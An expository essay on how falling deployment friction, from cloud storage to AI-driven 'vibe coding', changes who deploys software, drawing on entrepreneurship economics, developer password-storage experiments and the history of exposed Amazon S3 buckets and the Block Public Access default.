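# How easier deployment changes who deploys AI, and which safeguards platforms should set by default

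## What deployment friction is, and how lowering it changes who deploys

Deployment friction is the money, time, skill and permission people need to make software available to others. For a long time, putting a service on the internet meant buying servers and having a programmer to run them. Rented cloud storage, app stores, tools for building applications without code, and online access to AI models each reduced this friction. AI systems now write and publish whole applications from a plain-language description. More people deploy software as a result, and a common worry is that the newcomers know less about doing it safely, which would make the average system in use worse. This worry is based on an argument about selection that depends on a condition that may or may not hold.

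### The terms, by way of a membership form

When the secretary of a tennis club builds an online membership form, the secretary is the *deployer*, the person or organisation that puts a system into use for others or for itself. The company behind the form builder is the *platform*, as is anyone who supplies the hosting, store or model that a deployer uses. The secretary's deployment friction is the subscription fee, two evenings of work, anything the secretary has to learn, and the need for the committee's consent. *Safety practice* is what a deployer does to keep the system from harming anyone, which here might mean signing out and checking whether a stranger can open the list of junior members' phone numbers.

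A *platform default* is a setting that applies unless the deployer changes it. For example, the form builder might hide all responses from everyone except the form's owner until the owner changes the setting. A *fixed limit* applies to everyone, and no deployer can switch it off. The company might, for instance, refuse to send any form over an unencrypted connection. A *gate* is a check that a deployer must pass before a system goes live or gains a power. For example, the company may ask the club for proof of identity before letting it collect fees through the form. A deployer who disagrees with a default can change it in a click or two, but a fixed limit can rule out a legitimate use altogether. Gates take time from careful and careless people alike, so adding one restores some of the friction.

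The EU's AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly. *Article 3* limits the word to users of AI systems and excludes anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A hobbyist who puts up a chatbot for friends is a deployer in the broad sense but probably not under the Act.

### The selection argument

People deploy AI when the benefit they expect exceeds the effort required. That effort depends on skill. A programmer can set up a database in an hour, while a club secretary might need a month. For any given benefit, there is therefore a skill level below which deploying isn't worth the effort. Reducing friction lowers this cut-off. The new deployers are less skilled than those who were already deploying, so average skill falls. In practice, benefits vary from person to person and the cut-off isn't sharp, but average skill still tends to fall.

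In *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?*, Branstetter, Lima and colleagues model the same logic for people who start firms. Each person has an entrepreneurial ability h, a wage w that they could earn or match elsewhere, and a one-time cost F of opening a firm. A founder who hires the best number of workers earns h/(4w) before luck and the entry cost. The founder can close the firm after one period if luck is bad, so the option to continue has value of its own. A person opens a firm when the expected first-period gain over the wage, plus that option value, at least covers F. The ability at which they are equal is the cut-off ĥ, which rises with F. A firm's chance of surviving into the second period also rises with h, so average survival depends on E(h | h ≥ ĥ), the mean ability of everyone above the cut-off. Lowering F therefore reduces both that mean and average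 survival.

In this model, everyone faces the same friction, F, but ability raises the reward from deploying. F therefore still screens for ability, because people deploy only if they expect the reward to outweigh it.

Before 2005, starting a firm in Portugal took 11 procedures, 20 forms, 54 to 78 days and almost 2,000 euros. The government then introduced one-stop shops, county by county, which cut this to about an hour and 360 euros. Branstetter and colleagues found that the reform raised the number of start-ups by about 17%. Between the year before a shop opened and the year after, the share of first-time founders rose from 54.8% to 58.1%, and two-year survival fell from 83.3% to 80.1%. The extra firms were mostly small, in farming, construction and retail, with less educated owners. These results fit the model, though the fall in survival is modest for such a large cut in cost.

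### The condition it rests on

In the model, a founder's survival depends on the same ability that let them start the business. Safe deployment may depend on a different skill from the one needed to deploy at all. Let s be a deployer's skill at overcoming friction, s\* the minimum needed to deploy, and g their safety skill, which includes knowing what a stranger can reach, which permissions to withhold, and what to test. The average safety skill of deployers is E(g | s ≥ s\*). Lowering s\* reduces this average only if g tends to rise with s. If the two are unrelated, newcomers are as careful as existing deployers, so the average stays the same and only the number of failures grows. If g tends to fall as s rises, the average would improve.

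Which part of the friction falls therefore matters a good deal. Configuring a server by hand takes some knowledge of networks, which plausibly overlaps with knowing who can access the server. Paying for the server takes a credit card but no such knowledge.

After a French reform, business entry rose without any visible loss of quality. Unemployed people used to forfeit their benefits when they started a business, but from 2001 a new agreement let them keep a claim on those benefits for up to three years. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) compared industries by how exposed they were to the change. The number of new firms grew by 14 percentage points more in the most exposed quarter of industries than in the least exposed. The new firms started smaller, but they failed, hired and grew at much the same rates as firms from before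 the reform, and their founders' education levels hadn't changed.

Hombert and colleagues compare two views. In what they call the selection view, talent varies widely, so easier entry brings in weaker founders. In the experimentation view, talent is spread more evenly, and easier entry brings in capable people whom risk had kept out. Their data support the experimentation view. In France, the barrier that fell was fear of losing an income, which capable people also feel. Neither the French nor the Portuguese research measured safety, so the two cases show only that easier entry can bring in either weaker or capable founders.

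### Composition, behaviour and scale

Even where harm rises after friction falls, selection is only one possible cause. Divide deployers into experts and novices, and write

flawed deployments = N × (pₑrₑ + pₙrₙ)

where N is the number of deployments, pₑ and pₙ are the shares that experts and novices account for, and rₑ and rₙ are the rates at which each group leaves a serious flaw.

The *composition effect* is a change in the shares of novices and experts. If novices do worse than experts, the overall flaw rate rises as they make up more of the total, even when neither group's rate changes. Detecting this requires separate flaw rates for each group. The *behaviour effect* is a change in how the same people work, such as checking less because the tool makes everything look finished. Detecting it requires following the same deployers from before friction falls to after. The *scale effect*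 is the growth in N, the number of deployments, and it shows up as more incidents at an unchanged rate per deployment. Scale is the easiest of the three to find. Launches on Product Hunt, a website where people announce new digital products, rose 40% between 2022 and 2023, and solo founders drove most of the rise (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026, *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*).

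An incident count alone cannot separate the three. Even group rates can mislead, because a new tool may write better or worse code or come with a different default, which would change rₑ and rₙ even if everyone were as careful as before.

Research on cloud computing shows how to separate changes in composition from changes in behaviour. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing by the hour, so internet start-ups no longer had to buy hardware before they knew whether anyone wanted their product. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compared the industries that gained most from this with industries that gained little. In the industries that gained most, first funding rounds shrank by about 20%. Investors backed younger founders with less experience of starting companies, which is a change in composition. They also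 supervised founders less, as shown by a fall of about 14% in the chance that a first-round investor took a board seat. That fall could also have been a change in composition, because new, more hands-off investors had entered the market. But it remained when Ewens and colleagues compared each investor's deals with that investor's other deals, both earlier and parallel. Established investors had therefore changed their behaviour too, and supervised less in the cases where inexperienced founders could most have used it.

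More of these start-ups failed, but those that reached a second funding round gained up to 20% more in value between rounds than comparable firms elsewhere. Cheap entry had let in start-ups that were unlikely to succeed, and a few of them did very well. An application with a security flaw may also do well, but the flaw itself has no benefit.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. Experts leave a serious flaw in 5% of their deployments and novices in 30%. When friction is high, 90 experts and 10 novices deploy, and when it falls, 100 experts and 500 novices deploy. The platform then introduces a safer default, which cuts the flaw rates to 4% for experts and 10% for novices.

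| Situation (invented figures) | Experts | Novices | Flawed deployments | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High friction | 90 | 10 | 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 of 100 | 7.5% |
| Low friction | 100 | 500 | 5 + 150 = 155 of 600 | about 26% |
| Low friction, safer default | 100 | 500 | 4 + 50 = 54 of 600 | 9% |

Flawed deployments rise from 7.5 to 155, an increase of 147.5. Scale accounts for 37.5 of that, since 600 deployments at the old 7.5% rate would have produced 45 flawed ones. The other 110 come from composition. The example has no behaviour effect because it holds each group's rate fixed until the default changes. If safety skill had been unrelated to the old friction, everyone would have failed at 7.5% and the total would have been 45.

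The safer default then removes 101 flaws, 100 of them in novices' deployments. The flaw rate falls from 26% to 9%, close to its original level, but the 54 remaining flawed systems are still about seven times the original count. To get back to 7.5 flawed systems among 600, the overall rate would have to be 1.25%, far below the experts' original rate. A platform that reports its failure rate and a hospital or regulator that deals with each failure could therefore disagree about whether things had improved, and both could be right.

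Counting flawed systems also gives a recipe collection the same weight as a clinic's patient list. The European Commission's text of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Severity depends on how many people use a system and how sensitive its data is. Those people often had no part in the decision to deploy, and *Recital 13* of the Act notes that an AI system's use may affect people other than the deployer.

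If each expert's system holds data on 10,000 people and each novice's on 50 (both figures are invented), flawed systems expose 45,150 people under high friction and 57,500 under low friction. That is an increase of about a quarter, even though the number of flawed systems rises twentyfold. Under the safer default, the number of people exposed is 42,500, lower than under high friction. This reassuring result depends entirely on novices' systems staying small. One flawed novice application with 100,000 users would expose more people than all the other flawed systems combined. The sensitivity of the data also matters, since exposing 50 people's medical records may be worse than exposing 10,000 people's shoe sizes.

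### Vibe coding, the latest fall in friction

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code with little or no inspection. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025, and by the end of that year people were using it for almost any programming in plain language, according to Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, traces the practice from tools that completed a single word, through tools that suggested whole functions and chatbots that produced code on request, to agents, which are AI systems that run commands and edit files themselves. App builders such as Bolt and Replit now let people with no programming knowledge create an application through conversation and put it online. Vibe coding reduces the skill a deployer needs, whereas cloud computing mainly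 reduced the money. Of the old barriers to deployment, the skill requirement was the most likely to select for people who also had safety skills. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. Part of the problem, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), is that the AI also decides which parts of an application trust each other, often without human review.

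*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) gives the best picture of who does this. It reports a survey of 162 vibe coders, with 54 each of non-developers, novices and professionals. The typical non-developer strongly agreed that vibe coding let them build software they could not have built otherwise, while the typical professional was neutral. These non-developers are the newcomers the selection argument predicts, people whom the old friction had kept out. All three groups rated the code as similarly fragile, but they differed in how consistently they checked it. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on a fault because they could not follow the code.

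However, being a professional no longer predicted how often people checked the AI's output once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long they had used the tools, how many hours they spent on them and how much they still coded without AI. The amount they coded without AI did predict it. All of these measures are self-reported, and someone who reports always checking may only be testing that the buttons work. The survey is mildly reassuring about exposure, since 17% of the non-developers used vibe coding for production work, compared with 33% of the professionals, and the non-developers most often used it for hobby projects. Still, nearly a third of the non-developers were building web or mobile apps.

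Experienced people also check less when the tool is fast. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, some of which described experienced developers pasting error messages back into the AI instead of debugging. Of the 132 passages about quality checks, 36% described skipping them. That share can't be generalized to all developers, because the review left out experienced developers who had kept up critical oversight, but the review does show that beginners aren't the only ones who check less. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), professional engineers had shifted their focus on security from when they wrote code to when they reviewed it, and how long they had worked before AI tools arrived did not reliably predict how securely they worked.

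Results like that cast doubt on the condition behind the selection argument. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant produced fully secure code, with or without an AI assistant, though most were confident that they had. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), programmers working with Google's Gemini tended to write less secure code if they reported earlier security experience. The researchers suspect that these participants paid less attention because they were confident in their own skill.

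## Do skilled developers build more safely? Experiments with programmers

The selection argument holds only if people who are good at getting software running also tend to be good at making it safe. Researchers at the University of Bonn tested this on one task, storing users' passwords. Almost every site with a login has to do this, and the right method is well established.

A site should keep a *hash* of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. If it kept the passwords themselves, anyone who stole the database could log in as any user. At login, the site hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief can still guess passwords, hash the guesses and look for matches. To slow this down, the site mixes random data called a *salt* into each password, so the thief has to attack users one by one, and uses a deliberately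 slow function such as bcrypt. The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7 on these points. Bcrypt with its usual settings scores 6, the industry standard.

### Students, freelancers and company developers

In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) gave 40 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration function of a social network in Java. They told half the students to store passwords securely, and told the other half only that the study was about the usability of certain programming tools. Twelve of the 20 students with the security instruction hashed the passwords. None of the other 20 did, and only two tried.

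This was partly because eight of the 20 hadn't known that hashing and salting mattered. Others said they had put working code first, or that security wasn't part of the task. Across both halves, 15 of the 28 students who stored passwords insecurely said they would have done better for a real employer.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested that excuse by posing as a start-up that had lost its only developer. They hired 43 freelancers for a similar job at 100 or 200 euros each, and excluded one from the comparison because he suspected a study. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers given a security instruction hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't. The higher fee made no significant difference.

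Hashing alone also doesn't make stored passwords secure. Of those 13 freelancers, five used MD5, an outdated and very fast function, without a salt, and scored 1 out of 7. Another five scored 6. Eight freelancers in the whole sample ended up using Base64, which encodes text in a form anyone can reverse. One of them explained this choice by saying that the clear password was no longer visible.

Naiakshina (2020), in *Don't Blame Developers!*, added 36 developers employed by companies. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose stronger settings than either students or freelancers, but the security instruction still had a significant effect on them. Their advantage is the clearest sign in this series that safety skill rises with general skill, though it may also reflect habits and training from working at a company.

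Within both the student and freelancer groups, neither years of Java experience nor having stored passwords before had a significant effect on the security score. Among the students, security courses and part-time programming jobs made no significant difference either. These results are only weak evidence that experience doesn't matter. The experiment had roughly ten freelancers in each combination of instruction and fee, so it could detect only large effects, and 70% of the students had at most two years of Java experience.

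### Documentation, libraries and features nobody switches on

A larger experiment did find an effect of experience. In *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users* (2017), Acar and colleagues gave security-related Python tasks to 307 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only 162 of them stored login details securely. Naiakshina and colleagues report that participants with more Python experience tended to write more secure code, but that professionals did no better than students. Their account of security background is inconsistent. One passage reports no correlation with secure code and another reports a significant effect of security courses, so this result is weak evidence either way.

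Acar and colleagues also tested how reference sources and library design affect security. In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), 54 developers added security-related features to an Android app. Some could consult only Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, while others had books, the official documentation or a free choice of sources. The Stack Overflow group wrote less secure code. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), 256 Python developers each worked with one of five cryptography libraries. Simple libraries helped, but developers also needed documentation with plenty of examples. With most of the libraries, fewer than 80% of solutions were secure. In a fifth of the working solutions, the programmer wrongly believed the code was secure.

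The Bonn students' tools also mattered, but only after someone mentioned security. Half the students used Spring, a framework with a built-in feature for storing passwords, and half used a plainer framework that required them to build the protection themselves. Among students given the security instruction, seven of the ten Spring users hashed the passwords, and all seven scored 6. Five of the ten using the plainer framework did so, and those five averaged 4.3. The difference in scores wasn't statistically significant, although Naiakshina reports a significant framework effect when company developers are included.

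Without the instruction, none of the ten Spring users switched the feature on. Naiakshina and colleagues note that developers in an earlier programming contest also almost never used the password protection that came with their frameworks. A safe feature that developers have to find and turn on is not a safe default, and it helped these programmers little more than no feature would have. A warning at the right moment can do better. In another experiment that Naiakshina and colleagues describe, Gorski and colleagues built security advice into a programming library, and 73% of the participants who saw it improved their insecure code.

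### The same job with an AI assistant

Early experiments disagreed about how AI assistants affect code security. Perry and colleagues studied 47 students and professionals and found that participants using OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to think their code was secure. Sceptical participants who wrote precise prompts left fewer vulnerabilities. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found only a small effect on security when students wrote low-level code with an assistant. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so they are now useful mainly for showing that the result depends on the task and on how people use the tool.

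Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, repeated the password experiment with AI assistants available. In the first half of 2024 they hired 80 freelancers with an average of nine years' experience in software development. They told a quarter to store passwords securely, a quarter to use an AI tool and a quarter to do both. The remaining quarter got neither instruction. Everyone was allowed to use AI, including those who weren't told to.

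| Participants who hashed the passwords | With a security instruction | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Students (2018) | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers, first submission (2019) | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers with AI available, first submission (2024) | 30 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Telling freelancers to use AI didn't by itself make them more likely to hash the passwords. Two of the 20 who received only that instruction did so, compared with four of the 20 who received neither that nor the security instruction. Of the 20 who received only the security instruction, 16 hashed the passwords, as did 14 of the 20 who received both.

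Yardim and colleagues also report that AI improved security when people combined it with a request for security. Among the freelancers told both to use AI and to make the code secure, all 13 who used AI hashed the passwords, compared with one of the seven who didn't. But the freelancers chose whether to follow the AI instruction, and those who ignored it may well have ignored the security instruction too. When the instructions mentioned only security, AI users and non-users did about equally well (9 of 11 and 7 of 9). The large gap in the first group may therefore be due more to differences in who follows instructions than to AI.

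Screen recordings from a smaller laboratory experiment with 21 students show how the request for security changes what people take from an assistant. One student who didn't get this request asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and adopted all of its suggestions except bcrypt. Another, who had both instructions, didn't know what a salt was but copied a correct bcrypt example and scored 6. A third had trouble installing bcrypt and asked for something that needed no extra library. ChatGPT supplied a fast hash without a salt, and the student scored 2.

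In the second case, the assistant supplied the missing knowledge. If that happens often, the safety gap between experts and novices should shrink once someone has asked for security. But a novice who asks for an easier method, as in the third case, may not realize what that method leaves out.

### Programmers compared with non-programmers

Everyone in these experiments could program, so the experiments cover only the upper part of the skill range relevant to the selection argument. General skill may predict safety more strongly across the whole population than among Java programmers.

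The evidence on people who can't program is thinner. Feldman and Anderson observed people without programming training using AI tools to write code, in a study described in Fawzy and colleagues' review of practitioner accounts. The participants got basic programs working but had trouble stating what they wanted and judging whether the result was correct. The vibe-coding survey compared non-developers with professionals only on how often they said they checked code. Jha and colleagues suggest that experienced developers may be able to spot flaws that novices miss, but they don't measure the difference.

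None of these studies compares programmers with non-programmers on the security of what they build with current agents. Participants in the password studies mostly pasted code from a chat window in 2023 and 2024, so those results may not hold for current agents. A current agent may well hash passwords without being asked. If so, skill would matter more for decisions that an agent can't make alone, such as which club members should be able to see the others' phone numbers.

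### More code from the same people

Experienced developers can also build less safely, even when no newcomers are involved, if they check less of what they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally review before they take effect.

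Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The 246 developers who were active in both periods more than doubled their own output, so new staff don't explain the rise. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

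The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This change in behaviour wasn't simple laziness, because people were doing as much careful reviewing as before, spread over far more code. AI raised output by similar amounts among junior and senior engineers, so seniority didn't protect the company from the extra volume.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence about security. Developers revert a change after they notice a problem, and most security flaws leave the software working normally. In the experiment by Yardim and colleagues, 41 freelancers first submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, and all 41 submissions worked, so a count of reverts would have missed the flaw in every one. Less careful review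 could even keep the count low, because fewer people would read the code closely enough to find a reason to revert it. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss defects and incidents, and that the growing volume of changes dilutes the share. They didn't measure security directly, so it is unclear whether the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention.

In open-source projects, where outsiders can propose changes, AI-assisted code may get less checking when it comes from the people who know the project least. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that AI-assisted changes from contributors with little ownership of a project's code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI. Ownership measures familiarity with a project, not general skill, and newcomers' changes may have received less scrutiny because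 they were smaller or safer.

### How well skill, knowledge and a request predict safety

Of the three, a request for security has the strongest evidence, because the researchers assigned it at random and it made a large difference in every group. The company developers and the experienced Python programmers show that general skill predicts safer results to some degree, but it poorly predicts what an individual will do when nobody mentions security. The evidence on security knowledge is the least conclusive. Courses made no detectable difference among the Bonn students, and participants often didn't use what they knew. A prompt to think about security can also be too vague to have much effect. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) found that developers told to write a specification first stored passwords only slightly more securely than others, and only 38% of all participants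 remembered to hash them.

The selection argument assumes that skilled developers build more safely, which holds only loosely among programmers. When nobody asks for security, skilled people protect stored passwords a fifth of the time or less, so newcomers can hardly do much worse. The gap should be larger when someone does ask, because deployers then need to know how to secure the passwords or have a tool that does it for them.

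A newcomer may be less likely to be asked to store passwords securely. A freelancer has a client, and a company developer has colleagues and written requirements, but the tennis club's secretary, building alone, is both client and developer. The request can also come after the code is written. When researchers told freelancers that their finished code stored passwords in plain text, 12 of 18 in the 2019 experiment and 33 of 41 in the 2024 one then hashed them. In 2019, the extra work took a median of about three hours.

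## Cloud storage: publicly readable Amazon buckets and the change of default

In the password experiments, programmers mostly protected data when someone asked them to. For a company's stored files, the person asking was often a server administrator, who set up the machine, decided who could log in and usually kept it behind a firewall, which blocks outside connections. Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) rents out storage that developers can set up without an administrator. Anyone with an account can create a *bucket*, a named container for files, within minutes and pay only for what they use.

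The firewall had also limited the damage from mistakes. *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) points out that a wrong permission on an internal server exposes files inside the company, whereas the same error in public cloud storage can expose them to the whole internet. People who ran their own servers made mistakes too. The paper cites an earlier scan of 13.8 million servers running FTP, an older system for transferring files, which found that 1.1 million (8%) let anyone log in anonymously.

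Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that runs S3, divides security work with its customers under what it calls the *Shared Responsibility Model*. For S3, AWS looks after the hardware, the operating system and the storage software. The customer manages the data, decides how sensitive it is, chooses encryption options and sets the permissions. A customer who rents a whole virtual server has more to do, such as installing security updates and configuring a firewall. S3 customers are therefore spared most of an administrator's chores, but they still decide who can read their files and are responsible if they make a bucket public by mistake.

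### How a private bucket becomes public

S3 buckets have always been private by default, and owners exposed them while trying to give someone access. Owners could grant access with an *access list*, which is attached to a bucket or a single file and records who may read it, write to it or change its permissions. They could also use a *bucket policy*, a set of rules in code that can cover thousands of files at once. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted five ways to control access to a bucket, some of them older than Amazon's general permission system. An owner who sees that one of these blocks public access can easily miss that another allows it.

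The labels were also misleading. One option gave access to "authenticated users", which sounds like the owner's own staff. Censys' *It's Raining Buckets* explains that it meant anyone with an AWS account, and a basic account is free. *State of AWS Security* (2022), from the monitoring software company Datadog, suggests another cause. Teams that keep getting "access denied" errors may loosen the permissions until the errors stop. The application then works, and nothing looks wrong to its builders.

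Each bucket has a web address that contains its name. Anyone can guess a name, request the address and learn from the reply whether the bucket is open, private or nonexistent. Researchers in California set up hundreds of decoy buckets and confirmed that strangers find buckets this way, according to APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024). For *Stratosphere* (2021), Cable, Gregory and colleagues set up 35 open decoys on each of three cloud services and saw uninvited requests within 24 hours. AWS took four months to warn them that their buckets were open, and the other two services never did.

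### Who left buckets open

Many of the best-known exposures came from large organisations and their contractors. In 2017 a partner of the phone company Verizon exposed about six million customer records, including home addresses and account PINs. Someone privately alerted Verizon on 13 June, but Censys reports that the bucket stayed open until 22 June. The same year, an open bucket exposed data on 198 million US voters. ReliaQuest's *When Sharing Is Not Caring* mentions this case as one of a nearly monthly series. Accenture, a large technology consulting firm, left open several buckets containing access keys and login details.

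A bucket that strangers can write to poses a different danger. In February 2018, a *Los Angeles Times* site was running code that used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Continella and colleagues trace this to a bucket that let anyone overwrite the site's files.

These deployers were established organisations that could afford experts. Security Boulevard's *There’s a Hole in My AWS S3 Bucket!* (2018) lists Verizon, Dow Jones and the wrestling company WWE, and asks why large organisations make such basic errors. Large organisations may appear in such lists partly because journalists report on them. A tennis club that exposes 50 members' phone numbers doesn't make the news, so a list of famous leaks is weak evidence of which deployers make more mistakes. It does show that employing security staff isn't enough, since the developer who creates the bucket may never speak to them.

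### What scans of the internet found

There is no public directory of buckets, so researchers have to guess names, as attackers do. In 2013, the security company Rapid7 checked 12,328 buckets this way and found that 1,951 (16%) were public, according to ITPro's *AWS S3 problems*. The public buckets held some 126 billion files, about 60% of them images.

Continella and colleagues scanned Amazon S3 between February and June 2018. They guessed bucket names from short letter combinations and altered dictionary words, looked for links to buckets on the home pages of a million popular websites, and searched records of internet address lookups. They found 240,461 buckets. Anyone could list the files in 14.2% of these and read at least some of the files in 11.4%. The researchers also tested whether strangers could write to the buckets by trying to add a text file explaining the problem to the owner,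 and succeeded in 2.7%.

Cable and colleagues borrowed techniques for cracking passwords to find buckets. They trained programs on the names of known buckets to guess others that followed similar patterns. With buckets from other sources added, they had 2.1 million across Amazon, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. About 173,000 of these, or 8%, had files that anyone could list, although the paper gives the figure as 13%.

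The fall from 16% to 14% to 8% doesn't show an improvement, because the three samples differ. When Cable and colleagues rebuilt the 2018 name guesser, over 99% of the names it found were three or four characters long. Public buckets with security problems were twice as likely as other public buckets to have names that are hard to guess, so a scan that finds mostly short names misses many of the buckets with problems.

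A public bucket isn't necessarily a mistake, since people use them to host websites and share datasets. Cable and colleagues therefore searched the file names, without opening the files, for signs of sensitive content such as database copies, backups and cryptographic keys. They found such signs in 10.6% of public buckets, or roughly 18,000, which is a little under 1% of all the buckets they found. This figure is more useful for judging accidental leaks than the 8% of buckets that were public, though a search by file name can flag harmless files and miss sensitive ones.

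The scans also can't show how skilled the owners were. Continella and colleagues couldn't contact most owners, because a bucket's name isn't publicly linked to a person. Cable and colleagues identified ten organisations from their file names, including a travel agency with more than 8,000 travel documents, a defence contractor and a company that sells identity protection. They reported the exposure to all ten, and six replied. Five of the ten buckets were still public when the researchers published.

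### Did easier entry make buckets less safe?

Cable and colleagues come closest to testing the selection argument in cloud storage. They looked for public buckets that let strangers add or delete files or change permissions, which hardly any owner would want. On Amazon, buckets last updated within the past year were on average four times as likely to have this problem as those last updated ten years earlier. They name the lower barrier to using cloud services as one of many likely causes.

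On Google's storage service, the share of buckets with this problem stayed fairly stable. If an influx of newcomers explained the rise on Amazon, Google's share should have risen too, unless Amazon attracted less skilled customers. Amazon's permission system had more than 100 separate actions and permissions, while Google's had 14. Cable and colleagues think that Amazon's system became more complex over the same years, and that its complexity is very likely why Amazon's record is worse. That would mean the platform's design mattered more than who was using it.

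The comparison has weaknesses. Owners may have repaired or deleted many older faulty buckets, which would make old buckets look safer than they once were, though the same should have happened on Google. Cable and colleagues could also read the permissions of only about a quarter of Amazon's public buckets. A simple permission system doesn't guarantee safety either. Alibaba offered just three settings (private, publicly readable, and publicly readable and writable), yet strangers could write to 57% of its public buckets with visible permissions, though that figure comes from only 123 buckets.

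### Warnings came before the new default

Amazon first tried telling customers that their buckets were public. In July 2017 it emailed the owners of public buckets. That November it added a "public" label to its web console, the website where customers manage their storage, and moved public buckets to the top of the list. In February 2018 it made an automated permission check free. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* says the November measures didn't seem to work.

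Cable and colleagues found that faulty permissions were less common among buckets from 2017 and 2018, when Amazon launched a tool for detecting exposed sensitive data and published several articles on S3 security. Within a year the share of buckets with faulty permissions was rising again, and by 2020 it was higher than before.

Cable and colleagues also found 7,475 messages in 4,769 public buckets, most of them left by strangers who scanned in bulk to alert owners. After a message was left, 46% of owners kept uploading files to the bucket without noticing it, in one case eight years later. Buckets that received a warning in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to be closed or deleted within a month as comparable buckets without one. Those warned in 2019 or earlier were less likely to be closed than buckets that had received no warning, probably because the attentive owners had already acted and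 the rest weren't looking. Most of the freelancers in the password experiments fixed their code after a warning, but they had a client waiting for a reply, while a forgotten bucket may have nobody to read the message.

### Block Public Access and the routes it covered

On 15 November 2018, AWS launched Block Public Access, a separate control that overrides any permission that would make a bucket public. According to AWS's launch post, *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* (2018), it has four settings, two for access lists and two for bucket policies. In each pair, one setting rejects new public permissions and the other cancels the effect of existing ones. An owner can turn them on for one bucket or for a whole account, and a bucket's settings can't loosen the account's.

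Before the default changed, an owner could expose a private bucket with one wrong edit. With the block on public access turned on, the same edit has no effect unless the owner also removes the block. Buckets were already private by default, but the new default is harder to undo by accident.

Amazon extended it in stages.

| Date | New default | New buckets covered | Buckets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
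| November 2018 | Block Public Access on | Those created in the web console | New buckets created by other routes, and all existing buckets |
| 2021 | Access lists off | Those created in the web console | New buckets created by other routes, and all existing buckets |
| April 2023 | Both of the above | Those created by any route | All existing buckets |

In 2021, AWS dealt with the overlapping permissions by adding a setting that disables every access list on a bucket and its files. Only policies then control access, so an owner has one fewer place to check. The setting also makes the bucket's owner the owner of every file in it, including files that other people upload.

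The "other routes" were typed commands, programs that call Amazon's service directly, and templates that create a whole set of cloud resources. For more than four years, the safe default applied only to buckets created through the website. Scripts are mostly used by experienced developers and companies that automate their work, so the website default probably protected newcomers best. It left out many deployers of the kind that had caused the famous leaks, though it makes sense if newcomers are the main danger.

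However, newcomers sometimes copy commands from tutorials instead of using the website. InfoQ's *AWS Announces Upcoming Security Changes in April 2023 for Amazon S3* quotes a reader who had seen many training exercises that rely on public buckets. An AI agent that sets up storage for a beginner is also likely to use commands or templates, so a default that applied only to the website would not protect that beginner either. Datadog warns in its *State of Cloud Security* (2026) that AI-assisted development and agents are turning familiar cloud mistakes into exposures faster and on a larger scale.

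AWS (2022) announced in December that both defaults would apply to new buckets however people created them. The rollout started on 5 April 2023, and AWS (2023) reported on 28 April that it had reached every region. After the change, scripts that created a bucket and then made it public failed with an "access denied" error until someone rewrote them. AWS's *Heads-Up* describes the fix, which is to create the bucket and then delete the block with a separate command that needs its own permission. Deployers with a good reason to publish files therefore have to do a little extra work, once. Companies had almost four months' notice to update their automation.

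The block is still a default, because the customer can remove it. A company can make it a fixed limit for its own staff, and AWS's *Block Public Access* page now describes a single policy that does this by stopping individual accounts across the organisation from changing the setting. This restores some of the control that server administrators used to have, but only in organisations that have someone to switch the policy on, so the club secretary working alone has only the default.

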